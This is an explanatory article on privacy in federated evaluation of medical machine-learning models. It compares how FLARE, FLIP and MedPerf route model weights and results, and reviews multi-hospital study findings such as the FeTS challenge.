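# Testing models across hospitals without sharing patient records: privacy in federated evaluation

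## What federated evaluation is

Federated evaluation tests a machine-learning model on patient records from several hospitals without moving the records. A central server, the coordinator, sends the finished model to each hospital. The hospital runs it on the records of its own test patients and sends back summary figures, such as the share of patients the model classified correctly. Each participating hospital or other institution is called a site.

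Medical models need this kind of testing because a model that does well where it was built may do worse elsewhere. Regulators want evidence from many places, but hospitals have good reasons not to hand over their data. In *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) list liability for theft or misuse, privacy law (HIPAA in the United States, the GDPR in Europe) and public distrust. They propose MedPerf, an open platform for federated evaluation. In a 2022 competition for models that outline tumours in scans, organisers used it to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents.

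### Training and testing across hospitals

Federated evaluation takes its name from federated learning, in which several sites train one model together by exchanging model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) instead of records. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) describes the usual cycle. The coordinator sends a starting model to every site. Each site trains its copy on its own records to produce a local model, then returns a model update, which is either the new weights or the changes to them. The coordinator combines the updates into one global model and sends it back to the sites. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the global model performs well enough.

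*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes federated evaluation as sending trained models to participants held out from training, who test them on local data. The survey also distinguishes federations of phones, which can include billions of devices, from federations of organisations, which typically have between 2 and 100 members. Hospitals form the smaller kind, which makes privacy harder to protect because one contribution is much harder to hide among five than among a million.

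Federated training and federated evaluation both send a model to each site and get back numbers computed from its records, but evaluation gets back far fewer. A site that trains a model with ten million weights returns up to ten million numbers per round, over many rounds. A site that evaluates the same model might return four counts at each of 100 thresholds, or 400 numbers in total, and send them only once. Karargyris and colleagues put the difference in information at orders of magnitude, and in their first description of the platform, *MedPerf* (2021), they called federated evaluation "a reduced-risk form of federated learning".

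Federated evaluation reduces privacy risk but does not eliminate it. *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Scheibner, Raisaro et al., 2021) compares three ways for hospitals to work together: pooling records in one place, sending locally computed statistics to whoever combines them, and federated learning. Federated evaluation is an example of the second. According to the paper, federated learning gives an attacker more information, because the attacker can watch the model change from round to round. But local statistics can sometimes be enough for membership inference, which is working out whether a given person's record was in a dataset. If the dataset contains only HIV-positive patients, for example, an attacker who learns that someone is in it also learns their diagnosis.

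Federated training and federated evaluation can each be done without the other. A company that trained its model on a purchased dataset can still use federated evaluation to test it, and *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) treats evaluation as a task that arises with or without federated learning. MLCommons, the non-profit behind MedPerf, recommends that medical teams do both. Its claim that federated training gives the same result as training on pooled data is too strong. In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point to systematic differences between sites that are hard to detect when nobody can see all the data, and to rare events that occur only once or twice at each site. They recommend computing a federated model's performance separately for each site and patient subgroup, which federated evaluation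 can do.

### Where the records go and where the weights go

The older alternative is a central test set. Hospitals copy records to one repository, and the evaluator runs every model there. This makes the results easy to compute, and the evaluator can look at individual cases when something seems off. But every hospital must trust the repository's host with patient-level data, and a single breach exposes records from all of them.

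In federated evaluation proper, the model's weights go to the hospital and the patient records stay there. If the owner offers a model only over the internet, the hospital instead sends patient data to the owner's server and gets a prediction back, and the weights stay secret. Karargyris and colleagues say that MedPerf can also accommodate such models, including GPT-4, and that hospitals would then rely on the provider's guarantee of legal compliance. A test can therefore run on a federated platform where the coordinator sees only results, while the model's vendor still receives patient data.

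### Counts, the ROC curve and AUC

The usual case is a model that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a given disease. For each patient the model outputs a prediction score, say 0.8. Whoever runs the test picks a threshold and treats scores at or above it as positive. Comparing those calls with the true diagnoses, the labels, gives four counts:

- true positives (TP): patients with the disease whom the model flags
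- false negatives (FN): patients with the disease whom it misses
- false positives (FP): patients without the disease whom it flags
- true negatives (TN): patients without the disease whom it leaves alone

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of sick patients the model classifies as sick, TP/(TP + FN). Specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy, TN/(TN + FP). The false positive rate is one minus specificity. Accuracy is the share of all patients classified correctly, (TP + TN) divided by the total.

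Suppose a hospital has ten test patients. Four have the disease, with prediction scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Six do not, with scores of 0.70, 0.45, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Three thresholds give:

| Threshold | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
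| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The model's accuracy is the same at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.50. It misses two sick patients at 0.75, while at 0.50 it misses one and raises one false alarm. A clinic screening for a lethal disease would probably prefer the false alarm to a second missed patient.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows a model's performance across all thresholds. It plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. AUC, the area under that curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive patient scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. In the example there are 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The positive patients at 0.90 and 0.80 each outscore all six negatives, the one at 0.60 outscores five, and the one at 0.30 outscores three, so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. A perfect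 ranking would give 1, and random scores would give about 0.5.

Nobody needs the individual scores to get an approximate AUC. Baykara, Ünal and Akgün (2024), in *FHAUC*, compute it from the counts, adding up the area in slices between neighbouring thresholds:

$$\text{AUC} \approx \frac{\sum_i (TP_i + TP_{i-1})(FP_i - FP_{i-1})}{2 \cdot P \cdot N}$$

Here $i$ runs through the thresholds from high to low, and $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of positive and negative patients. With the three thresholds in the table, plus the end points where the model flags nobody and everybody, the sum is 43 and the denominator is 48, so the estimate is 0.90. The true value is 0.83, and using every score as a threshold would give it exactly. The formula matters for privacy because a hospital can send counts without sharing any prediction scores.

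AUC measures only ranking, so halving all ten scores leaves it at 0.83 even though every predicted risk has changed. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) discusses 32 measures in five groups, including separate measures of whether predicted risks match observed frequencies and whether using the model would help in the clinic. Accuracy, AUC and the other measures are evaluation results, which are computed over a set of patients, while a prediction score is for a single patient.

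### What each party wants hidden

Four parties have something at stake: the patients, the sites, the coordinator and the model owner (the company or research group whose model is being tested). Patients normally have no role in the protocol, but they have an interest in keeping anyone outside the hospital from learning their diagnosis, or even that they were in the dataset.

A site wants to protect its patients' records and may also want to hide its own results. If a model scores 0.90 at most hospitals and 0.70 at one, the reason could be an old scanner, careless labelling or sicker patients, and that hospital may not want outsiders guessing which. The model owner wants to protect the weights, which may be valuable and which anyone with a copy can study. The coordinator has less to hide and is mostly the party the others want to hide information from, since every site's results pass through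 it.

In Karargyris and colleagues' design, one organisation may fill several of these roles, so a hospital that tests other people's models may also have entered its own. The sites may also be competitors. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) assumes that organisations have conflicting objectives and may try to learn about each other's data.

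### Curious, malicious and colluding parties

A claim that a method "protects privacy" means little unless it specifies whom the method protects against. *SoK* (2024), a survey of verifiable federated learning between organisations, gives the standard definitions. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but keeps all the messages it receives and analyses them for information about the others. A malicious party can deviate from the protocol in any way. An honest-but-curious coordinator would add up the hospitals' counts as agreed and then study each hospital's figures. A malicious coordinator might send a hospital an altered model, or run the same test twice, leaving out one patient the second time.

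The survey also describes an intermediate type, the forger, who may submit false data but otherwise follows the protocol. In federated evaluation, a forger could be a hospital that inflates its own model's results. Defences against curious parties don't help with this, and may make it harder to spot, because they hide the individual figures that would look suspicious.

*DHSA* (2022) sets a standard under which privacy must hold even if the coordinator colludes, by pooling information, with all but two of the sites. Suppose ten hospitals contribute to a total that everyone may see. If eight of them share their figures with the coordinator, the group learns only the sum of the remaining two. If nine do, the group can subtract their figures from the total to get the tenth hospital's, and no protocol that publishes an exact total can prevent this.

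Many methods assume that participants do not collude. Baykara and colleagues protect against a malicious coordinator, but they must assume that no site works with it, because all the sites hold the same decryption key and any one of them could give it to the coordinator. This assumption may be reasonable among a few hospitals with long-standing contracts, but it is less so in an open competition.

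### Two ways out of a hospital

Information about patients can leave a site through model weights and through evaluation results.

A model's weights carry information about the patients whose records were used to train it. The European Union's TechDispatch warns against assuming that models or updates are anonymous, because a model can partly memorise its training data. Federated evaluation makes no new updates, but it distributes the finished model, and every site that receives the weights can examine them for as long as it likes. If a hospital in Lyon trained the model and thirty others test it, the risk is to the Lyon patients, and any of the thirty hospitals could try to extract information about them.

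Evaluation results carry information about the patients whose records each site used to test the model. *DPAUC* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) focuses mainly on protecting labels, since in a medical test the label is often the diagnosis. It does not let participants send labels or prediction scores to the server, and it adds noise even to the counts, which it also treats as sensitive.

If a hospital keeps its test patients out of training, the test patients and the training patients are separate groups, and protecting one does not protect the other. Adding noise to an AUC does not change the model's weights, so it does not protect the training patients. Training a model to memorise less does not make a hospital's counts any safer to publish. Karargyris and colleagues state explicitly that MedPerf protects the data used for testing and leaves the privacy of the training data to the model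 owner.

### Protecting a patient and protecting a hospital

Both channels can reveal facts about an individual or an institution. Revealing that a particular woman was in the training data is a patient-level disclosure, while revealing that 40 per cent of a hospital's test patients had the disease, or that the model did badly there, is a site-level one.

How much site-level disclosure matters is debatable. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that inferring a general property of a dataset is not a significant privacy risk, because it doesn't single anyone out. That seems mostly right for patients, but hospitals may see it differently. *Whispers of Data* (2025) treats the exposure of institutional preferences as a separate harm when an attacker infers the mix of labels one participant holds.

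The distinction also affects how useful a formal guarantee is. Differential privacy adds noise to limit how much the output can depend on a chosen unit of data, which Avent and colleagues describe as either a single record or everything a single participant holds. Hiding a participant means hiding one person when the participants are phones, but thousands of patients together when they are hospitals. The published result would then look much the same had the hospital stayed out. With only five hospitals, a result that barely depends on any one of them is unlikely to be very useful. Guarantees for single records are more realistic, but they leave a hospital's overall performance largely visible.

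When a group is small, statistics about it can reveal information about individuals. Scheibner and colleagues note that statistics on a small group, such as patients with a rare disease, can be personally identifying. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* makes the same point about a participant whose data describe only one or a few people. If a hospital has two test patients with a rare disease and reports a sensitivity of zero, anyone who can identify those patients knows that the model missed them both.

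## How a coordinator sends models to hospitals and collects results

The files each party receives determine what it can learn from a test. Two federations that keep every patient record inside its hospital can still differ in who receives a copy of whose model, because their software routes the models differently.

NVIDIA FLARE is a useful starting point because its code is public and its standard procedure transfers more models than the alternatives do. *NVIDIA FLARE* (2022) describes it as a lightweight Python framework for federated learning that works with any training library. FLARE's documentation calls the sites "clients" and the coordinator "the server".

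In FLARE, sites test each other's models through a procedure called cross-site evaluation. According to NVIDIA's *Cross Site Model Evaluation / Federated Evaluation*, the server collects the results into a cross-site matrix, a table of every model's results on every site's dataset. Cross-site evaluation was a fixed part of the framework before version 2.0 and is now an optional workflow that a project can run after training.

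### The steps of a FLARE run

NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.workflows.cross_site_eval* carries out a run like this:

1. The coordinator clears out the folders from any earlier run, creates new ones, and settles which sites take part. Unless someone has supplied a list, it takes every site connected at that moment.
2. It asks each site for its best local model and allows 10 minutes for the reply.
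3. When a model arrives, the coordinator saves it to disk under the site's name and sends it straight out to all participating sites, including the one it came from.
4. The coordinator also loads the global model and sends it to all of them. Sites have 100 minutes to test each model they receive.
5. Each site runs the model on its own test patients and returns the results. The coordinator files them under the site whose patients they describe, and within that under the model's owner.
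6. When no requests are outstanding, the coordinator writes the whole matrix to a single file, `cross_val_results.json`.

The coordinator can start sending out local models before all of them have arrived, so one hospital's model may already be running elsewhere while another hospital is still uploading. A site that misses a deadline leaves gaps in the matrix but does not stop the run. Just before saving the file, the code prints the full matrix to the coordinator's log, so anyone who can read the log can read every hospital's results.

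FLARE lets each project choose which figures a site returns. NVIDIA's *nvflare.recipe package* shows that in jobs using PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, a script running at the site has to recognise a test request, compute the metrics and send them back without training. The script might return anything from a single accuracy figure to a long list of counts, so a hospital has to read it to know what it is disclosing.

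### What has changed in recent versions

Cross-site evaluation still routes models the same way, but it has become easier to switch on. According to NVIDIA, one function call now adds it to an existing training job, along with the components that find the global model and write the results file. The call includes every connected site unless it is given a list. A project could easily add it for the results table and give little thought to the models it sends to each site.

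NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* lists no change to cross-site evaluation, and NVIDIA's tutorial *Hello Cross-Site Validation* still describes the same two requests, one for a site's model and one to test a model. The release does let sites run jobs in separate containers that have access only to the data for their own study. NVIDIA plans to release version 2.9.1 in the last quarter of 2026 and version 2.10.0 in early 2027, and its roadmap mentions no change to the procedure in either.

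FLARE also still includes an older controller for the same job, which is the one the single function call adds. In NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_common.workflows.cross_site_model_eval module*, it has a setting named `cleanup_models`, which is off by default. The newer controller has no such setting, and it clears its folders at the start of a run but not at the end. With either controller, a project that wants the hospitals' models removed from the coordinator's disk should arrange for that itself.

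### Three hospitals and one global model

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have trained a global model together and now run cross-site evaluation. Each hospital uploads its best local model to the coordinator, which then sends the three local models and the global model to every hospital. This takes 3 uploads and 12 downloads. Each download leads to one set of results, so the matrix has 12 cells.

Some downloads matter more for privacy than others. Three deliver the global model, three return a hospital's own model to it, and the other six give one hospital a model trained at another.

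With $n$ hospitals and one global model, there are $n$ uploads, $n(n+1)$ downloads and $n(n+1)$ cells in the matrix. Hospitals receive another hospital's local model in $n(n-1)$ of the downloads. Ten hospitals would make 10 uploads and 110 downloads, including 90 downloads of another hospital's local model.

### Reading the cross-site matrix

Here is what the matrix might look like if each site returned an AUC. The figures are invented.

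| Test patients | Model A | Model B | Model C | Global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Hospital B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Hospital C | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Each row compares four models on the same patients and labels, so the comparison is fair apart from chance and any advantage the hospital's own model has. To choose a model, hospital A should look at the top row, where its own model scores 0.91, the global model scores 0.89, and the other two score clearly lower.

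A column shows one model's scores at each hospital. Columns are harder to interpret than rows because the patients change along with the hospital. Model A scores 0.91 at its own hospital, 0.80 at B and 0.70 at C. Much of the drop at C probably comes from C's test set, which may contain harder cases or less reliable labels, rather than from poor generalization. C's own model scores only 0.79 on C's patients, and the global model also does much worse there than at A or B.

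The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows each local model's result on patients from the hospital that trained it. These results average 0.86, while the six results for local models at other hospitals average 0.75. The gap of 0.11 roughly measures how much a model's performance drops at another hospital. The gap will be too large if a hospital inflates its own result by testing its model on patients it also used to train the model or to choose the "best" version. FLARE's workflow doesn't check for either kind of reuse.

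### What each party holds afterwards

After the run, the coordinator has the global model, all three local models labelled by hospital, and all 12 results. It can see which hospital's model does badly and whether every model does badly at a particular hospital.

Hospital A has the weights of all four models. It also knows how each one performs on A's patients, because it computed that row of the matrix. The workflow doesn't send the finished matrix back to the sites, so A doesn't find out how its own model performed on patients at B and C unless the coordinator tells it. B and C are in the same position with their own models.

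The copies are a bigger concern than the missing results, because the workflow has no step for sites to delete the models they receive.

Sharing local models undoes some of the separation that federated training provides. During training, each hospital sees only its own model and the combined one, but after cross-site evaluation it also has the other hospitals' models. Hospitals can train with secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator learn the sum of their updates but no single one. Unless the hospitals filter what they submit, FLARE's standard evaluation then removes much of that protection, because each hospital sends the coordinator its complete local model.

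### Sending models directly between hospitals

In the standard version of FLARE, all hospitals have to trust the coordinator, because what they submit may include trained weights, according to NVIDIA's *Client Controlled Workflows*. FLARE also has a client-controlled version for federations that do not trust the coordinator with weights. In this version, the hospitals send models to each other, and the coordinator only manages the process.

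The coordinator first tells the sites which of them will test models and whose models they will test. A site replies with an error if it cannot do its part, for example because it has no local model. One hospital also holds the global model, and FLARE picks that hospital at random unless the project names one. When hospital A is due to test hospital B's model, the coordinator sends A only the names of the model and its owner. Using NVIDIA's site-side code, A then requests the weights from B, runs the model and returns the results to the coordinator.

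In NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.ccwf.cse_server_ctl*, the coordinator first asks all the hospitals that own models to get them ready. If any of these hospitals fails to do so, the coordinator skips the evaluation of local models, whereas in the standard version it would fill in the rest of the matrix.

The coordinator still receives all 12 results, filed the same way, but no longer receives the three local models. The hospitals receive the same information as in the standard version. Client-controlled routing therefore protects against a curious coordinator but not against a curious hospital. If the hospitals compete with each other and the coordinator is neutral, the hospitals may be the greater privacy risk.

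### Testing only models the coordinator supplies

Hospitals don't need to exchange their local models if nobody is going to test them. FLIP, the London AI Centre's federated platform, builds on FLARE and has a procedure for this case. In London AI Centre's *flip.nvflare.controllers.fed_evaluation*, the coordinator loads a collection of models it already has and sends them all to every site in a single task, so no hospital uploads a model. The results are organized by site. With two models and three hospitals, the coordinator sends both models to each hospital and gets back three replies with two results each.

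NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_opt.pt.recipes.fedeval module* describes a simpler FLARE job that sends one finished PyTorch model from the coordinator to all the sites and collects their metrics. OpenFL, a framework that Intel developed, has a similar option. In its *Federated Evaluation*, the sites receive a model, test it on their local data, and return metrics for the coordinator to combine.

In the three-hospital example, testing only the global model takes no uploads and 3 downloads, and it produces 3 results, which form the last column of the matrix. This avoids all six transfers of a local model from one hospital to another. Hospitals that took part in the training have usually received the global model already, so the test gives them little or nothing new to examine. If the model comes from outside, say from a company, the hospitals receive new weights but can't learn anything about each other's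 training patients from them.

Testing only the global model is less informative. Without the other columns, hospital C sees that the global model scores 0.78 on its patients, but not that its own model would have scored 0.79. It can easily find this out by testing its own model on its own patients, without sending the weights anywhere. If all three hospitals did this and reported the results, the coordinator would have the diagonal and the last column, six of the twelve cells, without any local model leaving its hospital. The other six cells show how each hospital's model does at the other hospitals, and filling them by these methods requires sharing weights. A group that only wants to know whether its global model is good enough to use does not need them.

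A hospital can find out which procedure it has agreed to by checking the job's configuration, since the platform's name is not enough. FLIP's base library also has a controller for full cross-site validation. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.np.recipes.cross_site_eval*, a job meant for testing finished models from the server, without training, still uses FLARE's older cross-site controller and sets up each site to answer requests for a local model.

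### MedPerf's committee, containers and approvals

MedPerf organises a test around a benchmark that exists before any model arrives. MLCommons' *Overview* divides the work between three kinds of user:

- The benchmark committee creates the benchmark and decides which datasets and models may take part.
- Model owners submit models and ask to join.
- Data owners, usually hospitals, prepare their records, register a description of the prepared dataset, run the models and submit the results.

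In the design by Karargyris and colleagues, the committee specifies the benchmark's clinical task, patient population, labelling method and metrics. The benchmark also includes a sample submission that runs on synthetic or publicly available de-identified data, so model owners can see what a working entry looks like.

The coordinator sends the programs to the hospitals as containers. A container packages a program with the software it needs, so it runs the same way on different machines. MLCommons describes one container that prepares the test data to the benchmark's specifications, another that holds the model, and an evaluation module that manages the test.

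A shared evaluation module makes hospitals' results easier to compare. FLARE's single-model job lets a project give each site a different evaluation script, so two hospitals could both report "accuracy" but define it slightly differently. MedPerf's designers want everyone to use one well-vetted implementation of the metrics. Data preparation is harder to standardise and still needs people. MLCommons (2026) describes a preparation pipeline in which a person has to complete a final step before the software splits the data into training and test sets.

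MedPerf's central server registers models and datasets but doesn't handle proprietary models or patient data. Owners register a hash of each, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. A hospital can use the hash to check that the model it is about to run is the one the owner registered. Karargyris and colleagues say this design keeps the assets in their owners' hands. That is true of the platform, but a hospital that runs a container on its own machine also has the model inside it, so the model owner has to trust every hospital in the benchmark unless the test runs inside protected hardware.

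The biggest practical difference from FLARE is that MedPerf requires a person at the hospital, the data owner, to approve each model run and then approve the results before they leave. The software records both approvals for later audits. FLARE's cross-site workflow doesn't wait for approval, although sites can add automatic filters. A hospital using MedPerf sees its own figures before anyone else does and can withhold a result that seems to reveal too much about a small group of patients. It could also withhold a result because it is embarrassing, which would make the average over the remaining hospitals look better than it should, though the committee would know which result was missing.

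A study of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, used this workflow. According to MLCommons, the lead investigator registered a data preparation script, a metrics script and one model. Fifty-three sites had trained the model together on 10,208 brain scans. Seven sites then received the model, and none had to send a model of its own. Staff at these sites prepared their own data, a total of 1,568 scans, and started the evaluation from a browser. The investigator followed the results on a dashboard.

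MedPerf doesn't guarantee that outcome, however. If hospitals A, B and C each entered a local model in the benchmark and ran everyone else's, each would receive the other two models, making six transfers, as in the FLARE example.

### Who receives which weights and results

| Design | Weights sent to the coordinator | Weights each hospital receives | Results the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
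| FLARE, standard cross-site evaluation | Every local model | Every local model and the global model | The full matrix |
| FLARE, client-controlled | None | Every local model and the global model | The full matrix |
| FLARE, single-model job | None | The model under test | One set per hospital |
| FLIP, supplied models only | None | All the models under test | One set per hospital, covering every model |
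| MedPerf | None, only hashes | The benchmark models it runs | Whatever each hospital approves |

The designs differ much more in where they send model weights than in where they send results. In all of them, the test's organisers can see how the models did at each named hospital. MedPerf's designers intend to combine results across institutions before publishing them, which hides a hospital's figures from the public and the other participants, but not from the organisers. Changing how models are sent won't hide a hospital's AUC from the organisers, so a hospital that wants this needs a different kind of protection.

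Hospitals that trust neither the coordinator nor each other can combine two of the approaches. FLARE's client-controlled version has a setting that turns off local model testing. One hospital then sends the global model to the others, and the coordinator receives only their results. This makes most sense after what NVIDIA calls swarm learning, in which the software randomly picks a hospital each round to combine everyone's updates. The coordinator doesn't receive the global model during swarm learning, and with this setting it doesn't receive a copy during testing either.

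## What tests across hospitals have found

A hospital may want to keep its own results private, but each hospital's results are the main reason to test at several, because a model's average can look excellent while it does badly at one or two sites.

### The FeTS challenge

*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, the tumour-outlining competition that organisers ran on MedPerf in 2022. The models had to outline three regions of a brain tumour on MRI scans from 2,625 patients. Developers had trained them on pooled scans, so only the testing was federated. Twenty-four of the 32 test sites had supplied no training data.

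The main measure was the Dice score, which compares the region a model outlines, $\hat{Y}$, with the reference outline approved by an expert, $Y$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|Y \cap \hat{Y}|}{|Y| + |\hat{Y}|}$$

A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. If the expert marks 100 points of the scan as tumour, the model marks 80, and 72 of those coincide, the score is twice the overlap divided by the total number of points the two marked, which is 144/180, or 0.80. Two experts outlining the same tumour score about 0.83 against each other.

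The top-ranked model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most sites. The models did worse at several others, usually on the tumour's core and the part that lights up with contrast dye. The leading models scored close together at any one hospital, but each model's scores varied much more between hospitals. The overall ranking therefore matters less to a hospital choosing among them than how any of them performs on its own patients.

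Hospitals' average scores dropped moderately, and the serious failures occurred in individual patients' scans. In some scans, the top-ranked model marked a bright area as swelling around the tumour when a different disease had caused it. In others, it missed a small second growth. These failures occurred both at hospitals that had supplied training data and at hospitals that had not.

The reference outlines may have made the models look somewhat more accurate than they were. The organisers asked hospitals in the federation to produce the outlines by having specialists correct the combined output of existing models. One of those models used nnU-Net, the same software framework as the top-ranked entry.

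### Failed runs and faulty labels

Getting the software to work at every site took several weeks. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the most common container software, so the organisers converted every entry to another format. Some older models would not run on certain hospitals' graphics processors. Five sites completed only some of the tests, and the organisers left four sites out of the ranking. Computing time was less of a problem. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a single graphics processor.

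The organisers fixed most faults remotely, using emails, video calls and log files that the hospitals shared. If a program writes patient details to a log file, sharing that file can send them outside the hospital, a risk that is easy to overlook.

Some of the labels were also wrong. After the challenge, 16 institutions shared reference outlines for 1,201 patients. One of the organisers inspected them and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4 per cent), including empty outlines, duplicate scans and blood marked as tumour. Excluding these cases did not change the results significantly. When Zenk and colleagues sorted patients by the Dice score of a strong model, the lowest fifth contained 54.4 per cent of the major errors. A hospital could use this sorting as a partial check on its own labels before releasing anything.

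The scans stayed at the federation's hospitals during the competition, but the results that left included scores for individual patients, not just hospital averages. The ranking compared models patient by patient, and the paper plots a Dice score for every test patient, grouped by numbered institution, with the underlying data available to download. One Dice score reveals little about a person, but releasing one per patient discloses much more than releasing one per hospital.

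Even this was not enough to explain the failures. Zenk and colleagues say they lacked information about individual cases, which often remains unavailable for privacy reasons, and could inspect badly outlined scans only in the centrally held part of the test set. Explaining why a model fails at a hospital can require the scans themselves, even though one number is enough to show that it fails.

### The report of 95 and 63 per cent

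Mitchell (2026) writes in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, a news article in the trade publication IT Brief, that one model reached 95 per cent accuracy at one institution and 63 per cent at another. Mitchell links the example to FeTS validation work but does not name the model or the institutions, cite a study, or say how many patients were involved or what counted as a correct answer.

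The figures do not match the published challenge results, which use Dice scores and distances between outlines instead of accuracy. They may come from the second FeTS study, which 51 institutions had joined by August 2024, according to MLCommons. The size of the gap is hard to judge without patient numbers. If the weaker institution tested 30 patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 80 per cent. The example plausibly illustrates a gap between sites, but the challenge paper is much better evidence.

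### Intensive-care records in three health systems

Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, studied 122,251 intensive-care hospitalisations, one per patient. Of these, 22,000 were from the University of Chicago, 65,756 from Northwestern Medicine and 34,495 from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict 12 later outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator.

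They tested a generative event model (GEM), which treats a hospital stay as a sequence of events and learns to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. A simple classifier then estimates the risk of each outcome from the GEM's internal summary of the patient. They compared this approach with LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees. The table shows the average AUC over the 12 outcomes for patients held out from training.

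| Test patients | Method | Trained at Chicago | Trained at Northwestern | Trained at Beth Israel | Trained on all three, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | LightGBM | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.707 | 0.784 |
| Chicago | GEM | 0.801 | 0.776 | 0.784 | 0.805 |
| Northwestern | LightGBM | 0.730 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.804 |
| Northwestern | GEM | 0.796 | 0.809 | 0.784 | 0.818 |
| Beth Israel | LightGBM | 0.685 | 0.707 | 0.800 | 0.797 |
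| Beth Israel | GEM | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.821 | 0.824 |

On average, LightGBM lost 0.079 when used at another health system, and the GEM lost 0.025. The comparison probably favours the GEM. As the paper describes the method, the final classifiers are trained on each hospital's own training patients, so a GEM from elsewhere seems to have had local training that LightGBM did not. A hospital that received a finished model and ran it unchanged might see a larger drop.

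Pooling all the records helped surprisingly little. It raised the GEM's average AUC from 0.810 to 0.816, and LightGBM did very slightly worse with pooled than with local data at two of the three systems.

Burkhart and colleagues measured the effect of federation itself by comparing GEMs after a single pass through the training data. The federated figures here come from the better of two methods that average the sites' weights.

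| Test patients | Local model | Federated model | Model trained on pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.770 | 0.771 | 0.790 |
| Northwestern | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.802 |
| Beth Israel | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.808 |

The federated model scored within 0.02 of the pooled model everywhere, but none of the three hospital systems gained much over training alone, and Beth Israel did slightly worse than it had alone. A third way of combining the weights, FedAdam, scored 0.13 to 0.17 below pooled training. Five to ten rounds of federated training gave nearly all the benefit and 50 rounds gave no more, so hospitals could send far fewer model updates with almost no loss of accuracy.

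A federated model can also score lower than a local one when the sites are whole countries. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used Danish and Norwegian registries to predict death within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. On Norwegian patients, the federated model had an AUC of 0.791 and Norway's own model 0.802. On Danish patients, the federated model had an AUC of 0.805 and Denmark's own model 0.806. The researchers conclude in their poster that federation improves generalisability, because the federated model's two scores were the closest together. Its scores differed by 0.014 and the Danish model's by 0.015. That 0.001 difference is far too small to support the claim when each AUC is uncertain by about 0.02.

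### EXAM and the size of a hospital

An earlier study, from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, found much larger gains. In EXAM, 20 institutions on five continents trained a model to predict how much oxygen support a patient would need from a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) reports an average AUC above 0.92 on 16,148 cases. For predictions 24 hours ahead, the jointly trained model's average AUC was 16 per cent higher than that of models trained at single sites when tested on each site's own patients, and 38 per cent higher when tested on patients from every site.

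Those averages cover hospitals that differed widely in number of cases and in the share that tested positive. The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, the final version of the study, lists between 24 and 2,994 cases per site. The three largest sites supplied more than half of the cases. At one site, 4.9 per cent of cases had tested positive for the virus, while at six others all of them had.

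Flores and colleagues found improvements at every site, but say that sites with little data could hardly build a working model alone. Part of the 16 per cent therefore reflects how weak the smallest sites' own models were. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) found the same pattern in 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals (*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*). Federated training raised the average AUC by about 0.06 for a neural network and 0.05 for a random forest, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. Substantial gains came mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. This fits the intensive-care results, where even the smallest health system had 22,000 hospitalisations and gained almost nothing.

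### Testing at a hospital that contributed no training data

A global model's results at the hospitals that trained it do not show how it will do at a new one. Leave-silo-out testing estimates this by leaving out one site at a time ("silo" is another word for a site). With hospitals A, B and C, the group trains one model on B and C and tests it on A, trains another on A and C and tests it on B, and trains a third on A and B and tests it on C. For $K$ hospitals the average result is

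$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{AUC}_k(M_{-k})$$

where $M_{-k}$ is the model trained without hospital $k$ and $\text{AUC}_k$ is its AUC on that hospital's patients. The individual results matter as much as the average, because a new hospital could resemble the worst of them.

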